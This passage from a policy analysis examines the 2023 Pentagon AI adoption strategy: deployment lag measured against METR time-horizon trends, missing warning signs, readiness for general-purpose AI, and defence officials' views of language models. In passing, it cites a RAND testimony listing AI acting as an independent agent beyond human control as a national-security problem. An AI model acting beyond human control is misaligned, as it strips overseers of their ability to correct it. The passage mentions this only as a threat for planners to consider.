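|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 48 | 102 |

At any of these speeds, a one-month lag means using slightly less capable models, but a two-year lag means using far less capable ones. Faisal also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, and T is 3.6 months, models six months behind the best would have a horizon of about 13 hours, and models two years behind would have a horizon of about 24 minutes.

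The gap also keeps growing after a model arrives. If a new model takes six months to reach users and the department replaces it once a year, users are 18 months behind just before each replacement. The gap is then a factor of 5.9 if T is seven months, and 32 if T is 3.6 months. Frequent replacement avoids most of this growth, which is a strong argument for the agile approach. But the promise of "hours or days" covers only the final part of L, so a model that reaches users in a day is still a year late if contracting and security review took a year.

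These factors don't measure military usefulness. A depot that needs a list of its spare parts gains nothing from a model that can program for a week. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, which OpenAI released three months before the strategy's June text, had a horizon of only 3.5 minutes on METR's revised tasks, so the first few doublings after that were probably smaller improvements than the formula suggests.

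The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the lag formula. Small errors in the doubling time, T, do not cancel out, and they matter most over long lags. If T could be 10% higher or lower than 3.6 months, the factor for a 24-month lag could be anywhere from 67 to 170.

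Ordinary work may not follow the same trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from a broader index of AI ability, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If military staff work is as messy as the work at these companies, T is longer for the Pentagon's purposes and a given lag does less harm.

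However, the formula understates the gap if progress speeds up during the lag. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose T is 7 months in the first year of a two-year lag and 3.5 months in the second. The factor is then 2^(12/7 + 12/3.5), or about 35, instead of 10.8. This is one way progress could be "nonlinear", and it is especially hard on an organisation that bases its schedule on past experience.

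Decision advantage is relative to an adversary, so the adversary's lag matters too. If a rival can use the same models and takes M months to field them, the department is behind by a factor of 2^((L − M)/T). Two equally slow militaries are level, but faster progress increases the disadvantage from each extra month of delay. If the department is six months slower than its rival, it is behind by a factor of 1.8 when T is 7 months and 3.2 when T is 3.6 months.

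### What the department would measure

At the March 2023 hearing, Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee's chairman, asked Martell how Congress should judge his office. Martell wanted to measure outcomes instead of effort, and proposed:

- time to usability, meaning how soon people can actually use a new tool;
- the amount of decision-making based on data in each combatant command and in each regular meeting of three-star officers;
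- the number of dashboards that supply data to those meetings.

He admitted that it was "still unclear to me how we are going to measure these things" at every level that mattered.

Time to usability measures a loop's speed better than delivery time does, because a tool can be delivered and never used. But Martell measured it from when someone needed a new capability. Suppose a useful model goes on sale in January, nobody in a command asks for it until the following January, and the CDAO gets it working there in ten days. The time to usability is ten days, even though the command got the model more than a year after it went on sale.

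The department could not have learned how fast AI was improving from any of the proposed measures, or from the monitoring that Martell described to Breaking Defense. He said that developers train models on the past, so a model may stop working well "if the world changes", and he wanted companies to help the department watch for this. Such monitoring would catch a supply model that failed because a war had changed which parts wore out, but it wouldn't detect that a much better kind of model had come on the market.

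The strategy therefore only partly met the condition about feedback. Within a project, releases every few days or even every quarter would be fast enough at any of the doubling times above. But nobody had set a target for the total time between a model's public release and its use in the department.

### Mistakes, money and warning signs

Mistakes are easiest to undo in the business uses of AI. If a new version of a dashboard shows the wrong stock levels, developers can restore the old version the same afternoon. A strike on the wrong target can't be undone, and neither can a leak of classified data. The strategy prescribes the same agile approach for improving both office work and "kill chains". It does call for "risk-adjusted" governance and rigorous testing before wide adoption, and a separate directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, required senior officials to review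 some systems before development and again before fielding. But the strategy doesn't sort uses by whether people can reverse the errors, or explain how the agile cycle should slow down when they can't.

The strategy was stronger on authority, because it let components tailor their own plans. But a year is a long time between the CDAO's reviews. AI's time horizon would grow 3.3-fold in a year if it doubled every seven months, and tenfold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

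Money was harder to redirect because Congress controlled it. In written answers after the March hearing, Martell said demand for advanced digital tools in the combatant commands "continues to skyrocket". The $36.8 million his office had for fielding AI there in fiscal year 2023 would not meet that demand, so he had requested $225.5 million in 2024 for a wider programme that included data integration and experiments. The feedback from users was useful, but the response had to wait for the next budget. When the strategy came out that November, Hicks told DefenseScoop that without predictable funding it was very hard to project when the military would be ready for AI.

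The strategy's largest gap was that it named no development in AI that would prompt officials to reconsider the plan before the next annual review, though later guidance could have added one. The promised performance measures would track how well the department was carrying out the plan. Warning signs are most needed when change is hard to predict, and the strategy itself described AI's evolution as nonlinear and hard to foresee.

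The strategy could have included a signpost without forecasting AI progress. For instance, its plan to centralise AI platforms rested on the shortage of specialists. The strategy could have told the CDAO to test leading commercial models every quarter on a fixed set of military tasks, and to revisit that plan once a model could do a specified share of them without specialist help. The trigger would have to come early enough to leave time to act. If officials need 12 months to respond and want to be ready when models can handle 40-hour tasks, they have to start when models can handle tasks of 40 / 2^(12/T) hours, where T is the number of months that task length takes to double. That is about 12 hours if T is seven, and 4 hours if it is 3.6.

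## Does the text treat AI as a tool for existing missions or leave room for general capability?

The strategy assumes that the department will constantly revise its software, but it doesn't describe the AI that the software will include. It can be read as treating AI as a tool to help people carry out the department's existing missions, or as setting rules loose enough to allow a system with general capability, whether or not the department expected one. The wording mostly supports the first reading. The purchasing rules give some support to the second, though the strategy does little to prepare for such a system.

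### Better decisions, made by people

The Department of Defense described the latest advances as letting leaders "make better decisions faster" and wanted to draw on "the decision-making power of our people". In this account, AI supplies information and a person decides. Hicks described AI the same way at the launch, saying that AI-enabled systems could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate, according to the department's press release.

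The department also planned to invest in solving problems that the 2022 National Defense Strategy, its main statement of military priorities, had already identified, and to "fill validated gaps", which are shortfalls that officials have formally confirmed. Under this procedure, an officer starts with a known problem, such as too few ships to supply a distant island, and looks for software that would help. An officer who instead starts with a new general model and asks what it makes possible has no confirmed gap to cite.

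The five outcomes that make up decision advantage are just as familiar. Armies found the enemy, planned, struck, supplied troops and kept accounts long before they had computers. The department wanted to do all of this faster and better, and none of the outcomes depends on a very capable AI.

The strategy gives only one example of a user asking for something advanced, "an advanced decision support model with recurring excursion capability". In military analysis, an excursion is a variation on a basic scenario. A planner might model the shipment of a brigade overseas, then run the model again with a port closed, and again with a storm. The strategy suggests that such a user could start with a simpler dashboard to understand the current situation and "shape more sophisticated questions".

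The example is about getting useful results quickly, and it doesn't rule out building the advanced model later. It is sensible advice if, as Martell believed, most people who asked for AI only needed a dashboard. But it assumes the advanced model will be slow and difficult to get. A planner with a sufficiently capable general model could ask for the excursions in plain English and might have them before anyone had built the dashboard.

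The strategy also assumed that people would keep doing the work around AI. It named data architect, data steward and user experience designer as jobs for retrained staff. It used the word "automated" for managing records, running infrastructure and collecting performance data, but never for analysis or judgment. This is modest evidence, since a military has other reasons, including the law, to leave judgment to people.

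In the foreword, Hicks wrote that the department had been investing in AI "for over 60 years". A definition of AI that covers six decades includes many kinds of software and makes the systems of 2023 look like the latest step in a long series. The strategy also used "data, analytics, and AI" as a single phrase almost everywhere and mostly prescribed the same remedies for all three. The main exception was the plan to centralise some AI platforms because specialists were scarce.

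### The missing words

A search of the strategy's running text finds no instance of "generative", "large language model", "frontier", "artificial general intelligence", "general-purpose" or "chatbot". The closest matches are "next generation capabilities" and "foundational models", which were almost certainly ordinary statistical models. The strategy's three diagrams are unlikely to discuss language models, since they illustrate the agile cycle, the pyramid of needs and the choice between shared and separate infrastructure.

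The strategy doesn't mention language models, although ChatGPT had been public for almost seven months when the security review cleared the text in June 2023. This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text names almost no AI techniques. "Machine learning", "algorithm" and "neural network" don't appear either, and "autonomy" appears only once, in a footnote, as part of another document's title.

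Because the strategy avoids technical names, its omission of all four terms is weaker evidence that the drafters thought of AI only as a tool. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose drafters with that view would omit the terms 95% of the time, while drafters who wanted to leave room for general capability might omit them 50% of the time because they were avoiding technical names. The omission then favours the tool reading by a factor of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, and a reader who began with even odds would now give it a probability of about 66%. In a strategy full of technical names, drafters who wanted to leave that room might omit the terms only 10% of the time. The factor would then be 9.5, and the reader would reach about 90%.

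Hicks described the strategy differently at the launch. DefenseScoop and Federal News Network both quoted her as saying that it included updates for "recent industry advances in federated environments, decentralized data management, generative AI and more". A sentence near the front of the strategy credits industry with new tools for federated environments and decentralised data, but there is no similar sentence about generative AI.

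Hicks may have been thinking of provisions that would also apply to generative AI, such as those on commercial models and computing power, or she may have been describing the department's work as a whole. On 10 August 2023, about six weeks after the text was ready and twelve weeks before its release, she had set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. She wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the technology "has the potential to be transformative". The department's leaders were therefore taking generative AI seriously by August, but they dealt with it through a separate group. Hicks's statement accurately describes how the text treats federated systems and decentralised data, but it is wrong about generative AI.

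Martell's remarks that day suggest which commercial advance the drafters had in mind. Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023) quotes him on the "MLOps pipeline", the software an organisation uses to train, deploy and monitor its own machine-learning models. In 2018 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had concentrated on building a central pipeline. By 2022, he said, every major vendor sold one, so components could choose whichever they liked, provided they followed common rules on matters such as monitoring, evaluation and labelled data.

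That was a real change in the market, and the drafters responded to it. But such a pipeline mainly helps an organisation build and run its own models, while a general model removes the need to build many of them. The drafters could follow industry closely, as Martell did, and still have little to say about general models.

### Openings for something more general

Martell said the strategy didn't pick winning uses of AI because "Things are going to change next week, next year, next decade." A list of chosen uses would have tied the department to the AI of 2023. Leaving it out meant officials could later adopt a much more general system without contradicting the plan. But his remark applies equally to narrow tools, since a better program for spotting trucks also changes which military wins.

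Hicks goes a little further in her foreword, hoping AI would "create opportunities to employ novel operational concepts", or new ways of organising and using forces. The strategy calls for users to try early versions of software in the field partly "to identify new concepts for use", so a unit could discover something that nobody had asked for. This somewhat offsets the emphasis on validated gaps. For example, a unit testing a supply forecast might find that it can split into smaller groups because it now knows what each will need. But that discovery requires only a narrow forecasting tool and doesn't change the unit's mission.

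The expectation that AI would become "nearly ubiquitous" is weaker evidence, because many separate tools would fulfil it as well as one general system. Spreadsheets, for example, are nearly ubiquitous in offices but aren't generally capable.

The purchasing rules are the best evidence that the strategy leaves room for general capability. Under "adopt-buy-create", officials look first inside the department, then challenge vendors to solve a specific problem, and create their own software only as a last resort. This last option was intended for software that runs in real time inside custom military hardware.

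The strategy's preference for buying before building suited general models, because private companies were making the leading ones. It also encouraged applications built around APIs, which let one program send requests to another. OpenAI was already selling access to its models this way. A team could connect a general model to a defence application without an exception to the strategy.

The order of the steps probably slows the arrival of the first general model but speeds its spread afterwards. An office that wants summaries of maintenance reports might find that another command already sponsors a search tool that does part of the job. If officials apply the rule literally, the office adopts that tool, even if a general model on the market would do much better. If there is no such tool, the office asks vendors to solve that one problem, and a general model gets no credit in the competition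 for also being able to translate and write code. But once one command has sponsored a general model, the rule requires every other office to look there first.

The strategy also says that commercial models the department has "verified, validated, accredited, and fielded" can "then be customized for DoD use". Verification checks that a model meets its specification. Validation checks that it works well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use.

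This sentence is the nearest the drafters came to describing a general model. It describes a company's model that exists first and that the department adapts later, which is also how an organisation uses a pre-trained large language model. However, the sentence would fit a ready-made truck detector equally well, and accreditation for an intended use is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. Testers can count the trucks a detector misses, but they have no comparable single measure for a model that one person asks for a legal summary and another asks for a battle plan, and the drafters didn't suggest one.

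In October 2024, Biden (2024) set out an explicit expectation of general capability in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He described AI systems as "increasingly general-purpose" and wrote that a shared, multi-purpose AI might do many jobs better than the "individual bespoke tools" that agencies had used until then. Like the Pentagon's drafters, he made no firm forecast, and he called certain prediction impossible. But he judged that the forces behind recent progress, including better algorithms, more efficient hardware and growing investment, showed "little sign of abating". The memorandum came sixteen months after the June 2023 strategy, when there was more evidence to go on. Still, it shows that officials can state the direction they expect without predicting dates, which the 2023 strategy doesn't do for AI's abilities.

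### A test of readiness

A strategy that was ready for general capability would contain some practical preparations for it. Six are worth looking for:

- warning signs, meaning named developments in AI that would make officials reconsider the plan;
- early access to new models, so that the department can try them before or at their release;
- reserve computing, meaning capacity that the department can use if demand suddenly rises;
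- protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it;
- rules on which decisions people may delegate to AI;
- a plan for a rival's breakthrough.

Later official documents support this choice. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any that existed, including AGI. The committee's duties cover four of the six items. It must analyse where AI is heading, what infrastructure it will need, how people can keep making decisions and override AI, and what adversaries might do with AGI. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that the act doesn't define AGI.

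Biden's memorandum covers the other two by calling for voluntary government testing of frontier models before release and for protection of "critical technical artifacts", which would include model weights. Lawfare also reports that Section 6601 of the act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage.

The table applies the test to the 2023 text.

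| Preparation | Nearest passage in the strategy | What is missing | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | A yearly review, and a mention of AI's "nonlinear evolution" | Any development in AI to watch for | Absent |
| Early access | A route for accrediting and customising commercial models | Access before or at release | Partial |
| Reserve computing | "Abundant, flexible, secure" infrastructure, for demand that will "grow exponentially" | An amount, or a reserve | Partial |
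| Protection of weights | A warning that adversaries will target US technologies for "theft and exploitation" | Measures for models, as opposed to data | Partial |
| Rules for delegation | Testing, and a commitment to AI that is "governable" | Which decisions AI may make | Partial |
| A rival's breakthrough | An expectation that competitors will field AI "to enhance their capabilities" | A response to a sudden lead | Absent |

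The rating for early access is generous, because a purchasing route only helps once a product is on sale. In December 2024, the Department of Defense's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* still recommended ensuring that the department could license frontier models. It also recommended "proactive outreach and monitoring" of advances in industry and academia, and reported that even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. Three of the six preparations were therefore still unfinished eighteen months after the June text.

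The department had only partial control over protecting model weights, because the frontier labs held the weights of the most capable models. As a customer, it could have required suppliers to meet a security standard. The strategy's section on contracts mentions protecting companies' intellectual property, but only as something to balance against the department's changing needs.

The department had more guidance on delegating to AI than the strategy shows. "Governable", one of its five ethical principles for AI, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The directive on autonomous weapons, which the strategy doesn't mention, added detailed rules for weapons. Neither the principle nor the directive settles how much of a war plan or an intelligence assessment an officer may hand to AI. That question hardly arises with a truck detector, but it does with a general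 model that could draft the whole plan.

The strategy's clearest gap is guidance on responding to a rival's breakthrough. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony for RAND, Mitre (2025) asked senators to imagine a lab announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans in the field. If the lab were Chinese, a Pentagon official consulting the 2023 strategy would find advice to improve data, share tools and deploy quickly. Those steps would help over several years, but they wouldn't help the official decide that week which networks to disconnect or which American companies to call.

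Mitre proposed five problems as a way to judge how a defence strategy deals with AGI:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond in kind;
- a broad shift in the balance of power;
- non-experts who can develop dangerous weapons with AI's help;
- AI that acts as an independent agent, possibly beyond human control;
- instability from the race to build AGI.

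The 2023 strategy deals with a mild form of the shift in power, in which rivals gradually adopt the same technology, and barely covers the rest. But Mitre also told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it first. If he is right, the strategy's plan for rapid adoption is useful preparation for AGI, even if its drafters never thought about it.

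The marks involve some judgment. A stricter reader could mark early access and protection of weights as absent, leaving only two partial marks. A more generous reader could count the yearly review as a partial warning sign. It's hard to read the strategy as fully including any of the six.

The partial marks are also weaker evidence of what the drafters expected than they seem, because much the same passages could have appeared in a strategy whose drafters had never considered general capability. Most of the passages in the table would still make sense with "cloud software" in place of "AI", since any large organisation that depends on software wants plenty of computing power, a way to buy commercial products and protection against theft.

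### Free to change course, or ready to

An open procedure lets an organisation respond to whatever happens, but it doesn't prepare the organisation for any particular change. The hypothetical port authority could improve its plan by hiring its forty translators month by month, which would leave it free to switch to machine translation as soon as the machines were good enough. But it might not notice when they were unless someone tested them regularly. It would also need a policy on which documents a machine could translate unchecked.

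The text of the Pentagon's strategy strongly suggests that its drafters thought of AI as a tool for existing missions. The language about people's decisions, the validated gaps and the dashboard all support this reading, as does Martell's account of the commercial market. The missing vocabulary adds only a little support. The rules on choosing and buying software didn't prevent the use of general models, but there is very little evidence that the drafters expected such models or were preparing for them.

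A fair objection to the test is that an adoption strategy isn't the obvious place for all six preparations. Intelligence agencies track rivals, the weapons directive covers weapons, and Task Force Lima took on generative AI. The CDAO had also promised further guidance and appendices. The marks therefore apply to one document and can't show that the whole department was unprepared. The objection is weakest for warning signs, because the strategy set up its own yearly review.

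The gaps matter more the longer they would take to fill once general capability seemed close. The department could change a supplier in months if its contracts allowed it, so for suppliers an open procedure is nearly as good as preparation. New computing facilities can take years to build. Rules can also be slow to change. The directive on autonomous weapons dated from 2012, and the department didn't update it to reflect advances in AI until January 2023.

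## What did the officials behind the strategy think of large language models?

The strategy doesn't mention large language models, but the officials behind it talked about them often in 2023. Most thought the models were useful for some tasks and too unreliable for many others. Martell, whose office wrote the strategy, was among the most sceptical and doubted that the models could reason at all. Several other defence leaders were keener, and Hicks had a task force look for uses for them.

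### From "pixie dust" to "scared to death"

Martell was already sceptical of the demand for AI in December 2022. In Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI ‘pixie dust’*, he said too many managers didn't know what their data showed and wanted "magical pixie dust called AI" to fix that. He expected them to stop wanting this once they could see the value of their data. The same outlook later led him to call AI without good data "a fool's errand". He also said an organisation with sound data would be "open to innovations as they come along", so he saw data work as preparation for whatever AI came next.

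Asked about generative AI at a military technology conference in Baltimore in May 2023, the Pentagon's chief AI officer replied, "Yeah, I'm scared to death," as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023) reported. He feared that adversaries would use models like ChatGPT for disinformation, because the models write fluently and with authority even when they are wrong. He also feared that the department's own staff would believe them too readily. He asked companies to build tools for detecting false or machine-made content, and said "we are behind in that fight".

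Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* adds that he wasn't necessarily against using AI, even in very high-stakes work. He objected to the idea that users could skip the work of training and monitoring it. He said every model was "already stale" on arrival because its makers had trained it on old data.

Martell was "scared to death" of a system that people would mistake for an intelligent one. His worry was nearly the opposite of the warnings that frontier labs were giving about very powerful AI, although his wording was similar.

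### Keener colleagues

The day before Martell spoke in Baltimore, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner opened a speech there with an AI clone of his voice. Skinner directed the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the department's networks. He called generative AI "probably one of the most disruptive technologies" in a very long time and said that whoever learned to use it, and to protect against it, would have the advantage. When reporters asked Skinner about Martell's remark, he said he wasn't scared.

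Skinner's chief technology officer, Stephen Wallace, wanted to try generative AI on office work, contracts and data labelling. Martell thought using it for data labelling was a mistake. He said AI labelling tools "just don't work" and that experts had to label the data themselves.

GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Explores Generative AI Utility in Combat* collected other views from that spring and summer. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said generative AI "definitely can make us better, faster, stronger", though he too advised caution. Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, said the technology wasn't reliable about the truth. He still asked his scientific advisers to study its military uses and wanted a permanent team on machine learning as soon as possible.

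The boldest statements came from outside the department. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a 19 April session with testimony from a researcher and two company executives. Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's chairman, said ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had reinforced the senators' instinct that AI would be "a game changer". Mike Rounds, the senior Republican, opposed a recent call by AI experts and industry leaders to pause development and predicted that AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition".

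Shyam Sankar of Palantir complained that the department couldn't use any of the leading language models on its secret networks. He wanted officials to give military users AI as early as possible and then improve it. Palantir sells software to the military, so he had a commercial interest in that advice, but it closely resembles the agile method in the strategy. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, agreed with Martell about data. He said most major weapons systems weren't ready for AI because the department had trouble getting even simple data out of them.

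Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, came closest to describing a technology with general capability. He told the senators that AI stood out for its rate of progress and its range of possible uses, and that it typically advanced faster than government policy. He recommended that the department's cybersecurity teams track developments in AI that could change cyberattack or defence, such as the automated development of cyberweapons. The strategy lacked a warning sign of this kind, though Matheny had proposed one ten weeks before its text cleared security review.

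Skinner and Wallace were more enthusiastic than Martell, but they didn't describe anything like general capability either. Wallace said generative AI would "augment our teams". Officials in the department disagreed mostly about how soon it would be trustworthy and for which jobs.

On 15 June, twelve days before the strategy's text was ready, Maynard Holliday, the deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, said, "We are not going to use ChatGPT in its present instantiation," but he thought language models had "a lot of utility". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon planning joint development efforts for ‘multimodal’ generative AI* (2023), he wanted the department and companies such as Microsoft to train models together on military data. These models would have to combine language with images and electronic signals, and the department would first have to label all of that material.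 He told DefenseScoop that it would take "months to years" to get such models.

Others at the same event expected a different kind of AI to be the most useful. Andrew Moore, a former Google executive who advised US Central Command, favoured "knowledge graphs", which map how things relate to each other. In Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT* (2023), he gave the example of a ship on a strange course, which software might connect to its owner and financing. Both his plan and Holliday's began with the department organising its own data, as the strategy's pyramid did.

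### A task force and a talk, one day apart

Hicks created Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, while the finished strategy was awaiting release. She wrote in the Department of Defense memo ordering its creation that the department had to explore generative AI and find ways to protect against its risks at the same time. She placed the task force inside the CDAO, which made Martell's office responsible for both the general AI strategy and the separate work on generative AI.

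The task force was to find the generative AI projects already under way, work out which missions and office routines could use the technology, oversee its introduction and recommend a long-term plan. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department stands up generative AI task force* (2023) reports that interim guidance on risks and good practice was due within 45 days, by 24 September, and that a shared environment for trying out models was due in the 2024 fiscal year. The department therefore expected to have this guidance more than five weeks before it published the strategy, which never mentions generative AI.

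There was a good case for a separate group, since a small team could study a fast-moving technology without delaying a plan that had already been through months of coordination. But the strategy did not cover how language models might change its advice on data, specialists or buying software.

On 11 August, the day after Hicks signed the order, Martell gave a talk on language models, *Shall we play a game?*, at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Hicks had written that language models could be "transformative". The abstract for Martell's talk said they were becoming synonymous with AI and called this "a dangerous detour in AI's development".

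According to VentureBeat, he argued that a language model predicts the next word from the words before it, and that with enough text and computing power, these predictions add up to fluent prose. People evolved to treat anything that speaks fluently as a reasoning being, he said, so they are "duped by fluency". But the model will sometimes "hallucinate", meaning it produces false statements that read just like its true ones.

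WeLiveSecurity's *DEF CON 31 US DoD urges hackers to go and hack AI* (2023) describes Craig Martell's demonstration. He had asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, and it answered that Martell was Stephen Baldwin's character in *The Usual Suspects*.

Martell could easily spot that error. He was more concerned about people asking a model about subjects they don't know, which he considered one of the model's main attractions. Checking such an answer imposes a "high cognitive load". Some invented numbers, in minutes, show why this matters, assuming the model takes one minute each time.

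| Task | Without the model | Checking the model's work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that has automatic tests | 60 | 5 | 54 |
| Draft a letter on a familiar subject | 60 | 15 | 44 |
| Answer a technical question in an unfamiliar field | 60 | 75 | −16 |

The model might be equally accurate in all three cases. It wastes time in the last one because the user has to learn the subject to check the answer, and a busy user may not check.

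Martell wanted the industry to agree on "acceptability conditions", or how often a model may be wrong in a given use. He demanded "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, when a soldier asks how to set up new equipment, because a wrong connection might cause an explosion. WeLiveSecurity suggests that an error rate of 20% might be acceptable for translation from English to German.

Strict conditions are very expensive to test. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below p, and the model makes no errors in n test questions. They need

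(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p when p is small

It takes 14 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 20%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300, and below 0.001% about 300,000, and each answer has to be checked against a reliable one. The amount of checking partly explains why Martell called for automatic ways to validate output, as The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* reports. He also invited the hackers in the room to attack the models and report what broke.

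### Was he right that the models can't reason?

Martell accurately described how language models produce text, but it doesn't follow that they can't reason. A model that has to continue the text "17 × 24 =" can repeat the answer if that calculation appears often in its training data. For a pair of large numbers that nobody has ever written down together, the only dependable way to predict the next digits is to multiply. Training a system to predict words can therefore push it to learn methods as well as phrases, though it takes experiments to find out how far it does.

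Later evidence contradicts Martell's view. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's coordinators graded its proofs at gold-medal standard. The problems are new each year and need long chains of argument. METR's time horizons for software work have also risen, from a few minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Martell spoke, to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, by Faisal's account. A week's work requires a system to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them, which is reasoning in any sense that matters to a military planner.

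Some of the problems that worried Martell remain. In the 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues on repairing tables, models often relied on familiar facts about films and hospitals instead of the evidence they were given. METR's main measure uses a 50% chance of success, far below five nines (99.999%). A model can therefore reason well enough to do a week's work and still be too unreliable to tell a soldier which parts to connect.

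Martell went further later in 2023, in an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday. "All AI is, really, is counting the past to predict the future," he said, and he didn't think the modern wave was any different. This describes the earlier pump-failure model well, since that model can only learn from old maintenance records, but it is a poor description of a model that proves a theorem no one had posed before. The remark matters more than his others for understanding what his office expected, because someone who thinks new AI works like the old kind has little reason to plan for a break with the past.

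### One use at a time

In the same interview, Martell made an argument that he repeated until he left office. He rejected the comparison with the nuclear arms race because nuclear weapons were a "monolithic" technology, while AI was a set of technologies that the department applied case by case, "verifying empirically whether it's effective or not". In his own car, for example, he used the adaptive cruise control, which he trusted, but not the lane-keeping system, which he thought was terrible. He wanted people to discuss the capabilities they needed instead of "the technology".

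He applied the same approach to language models. Speaking hypothetically, he suggested that low-risk uses might include first drafts of documents or code, since a person edits the draft and a programmer has to compile the code. Looking up information might also be low-risk if users could verify the facts. Task Force Lima was studying more than 160 possible uses at the time.

Hicks gave a higher figure, over 180, when she launched the strategy on 2 November. She also said that most commercial systems built on language models weren't "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", according to Breaking Defense. The department's five principles required AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hallucination makes a model less reliable, and a model whose makers can't explain a particular answer is hard to call traceable.

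Kathleen Hicks's examples of promising uses included debugging software and assessing battle damage faster. Jones (2024), in *AI Easier to Exploit Than Expected, Defense Officials Say; Kathleen Hicks Quoted*, adds verifiable summaries of open-source and classified texts. Hicks said that "not all of these use cases are notional", and that some units were already testing their own models under human supervision. CSIAC reported that William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, put the total number of use cases at nearly 200.

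Martell made his last major statement of this argument to a House subcommittee on 22 March 2024, shortly before he left the Pentagon. The Washington Times (2024) reported his frustration with companies that sold AI as "magic" and claimed that whichever country had it would win. He called that idea "fundamentally flawed" and said AI was neither "a panacea" nor "a Pandora's box". Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024) reported that he repeated that he was "very uncomfortable" with output that was hard to validate, and noted research suggesting hallucination might never go away. He said his successor's biggest job would be measuring the value of models over time.

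Testing a model for each use is sound advice for deciding whether to approve that use. A model that writes good code may be bad at reading radar signals, and an officer approving a system needs evidence about the job it will do. Such testing also protects the department from salesmen's claims, which plainly concerned Martell.

The argument doesn't settle whether one model could come to serve most uses. A single language model could both debug software and summarise reports, two of the uses on Task Force Lima's list, whereas a car's cruise control and lane-keeping are separate systems, and improving one doesn't improve the other. Officials had found more than 180 possible uses for one kind of AI within months, which was modest evidence of generality. The evidence wasn't stronger because many of the uses were still ideas, and different uses might have needed different models or extra equipment.

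Shared models also make the test results depend on one another. Suppose 180 uses each have their own program, and 30 of the programs pass their tests. Improving the program for one use raises the total to 31 at most. If all 180 uses rely on the same general model, a single new version might pass 120 of the tests. It might also introduce the same flaw into every use. An official who reviews the uses separately can approve each of them correctly and still miss both possibilities. To notice them, officials would need to regularly test each new model on the whole list and track the total.

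By 2026 the department was offering a few general models to everyone. It opened a website called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Fortune (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told every member of the department to learn the system and put it into their daily work "immediately". His order doesn't prove that the models work everywhere, but it is very different from choosing a separate tool for each validated gap, and Martell's argument gave no reason to expect it.

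### What Task Force Lima found

Captain Xavier Lugo, a Navy logistics officer, commanded the task force and also led Alpha-1, a set of shared services for parts of the military that were building AI. At an event recorded in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), he said Alpha-1's first service was data labelling, because so many programmes had struggled to arrange their own. His two jobs show that the department was still investing in custom models and labelled data while it explored ready-made models.

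The task force reported in December 2024. It found plenty of openings for generative AI in both military operations and administration, but units would have to experiment to discover which were worthwhile. The Department of Defense summary describes several obstacles:

- Computing was scarce, and its high cost, particularly for advanced models, was a barrier to wider use.
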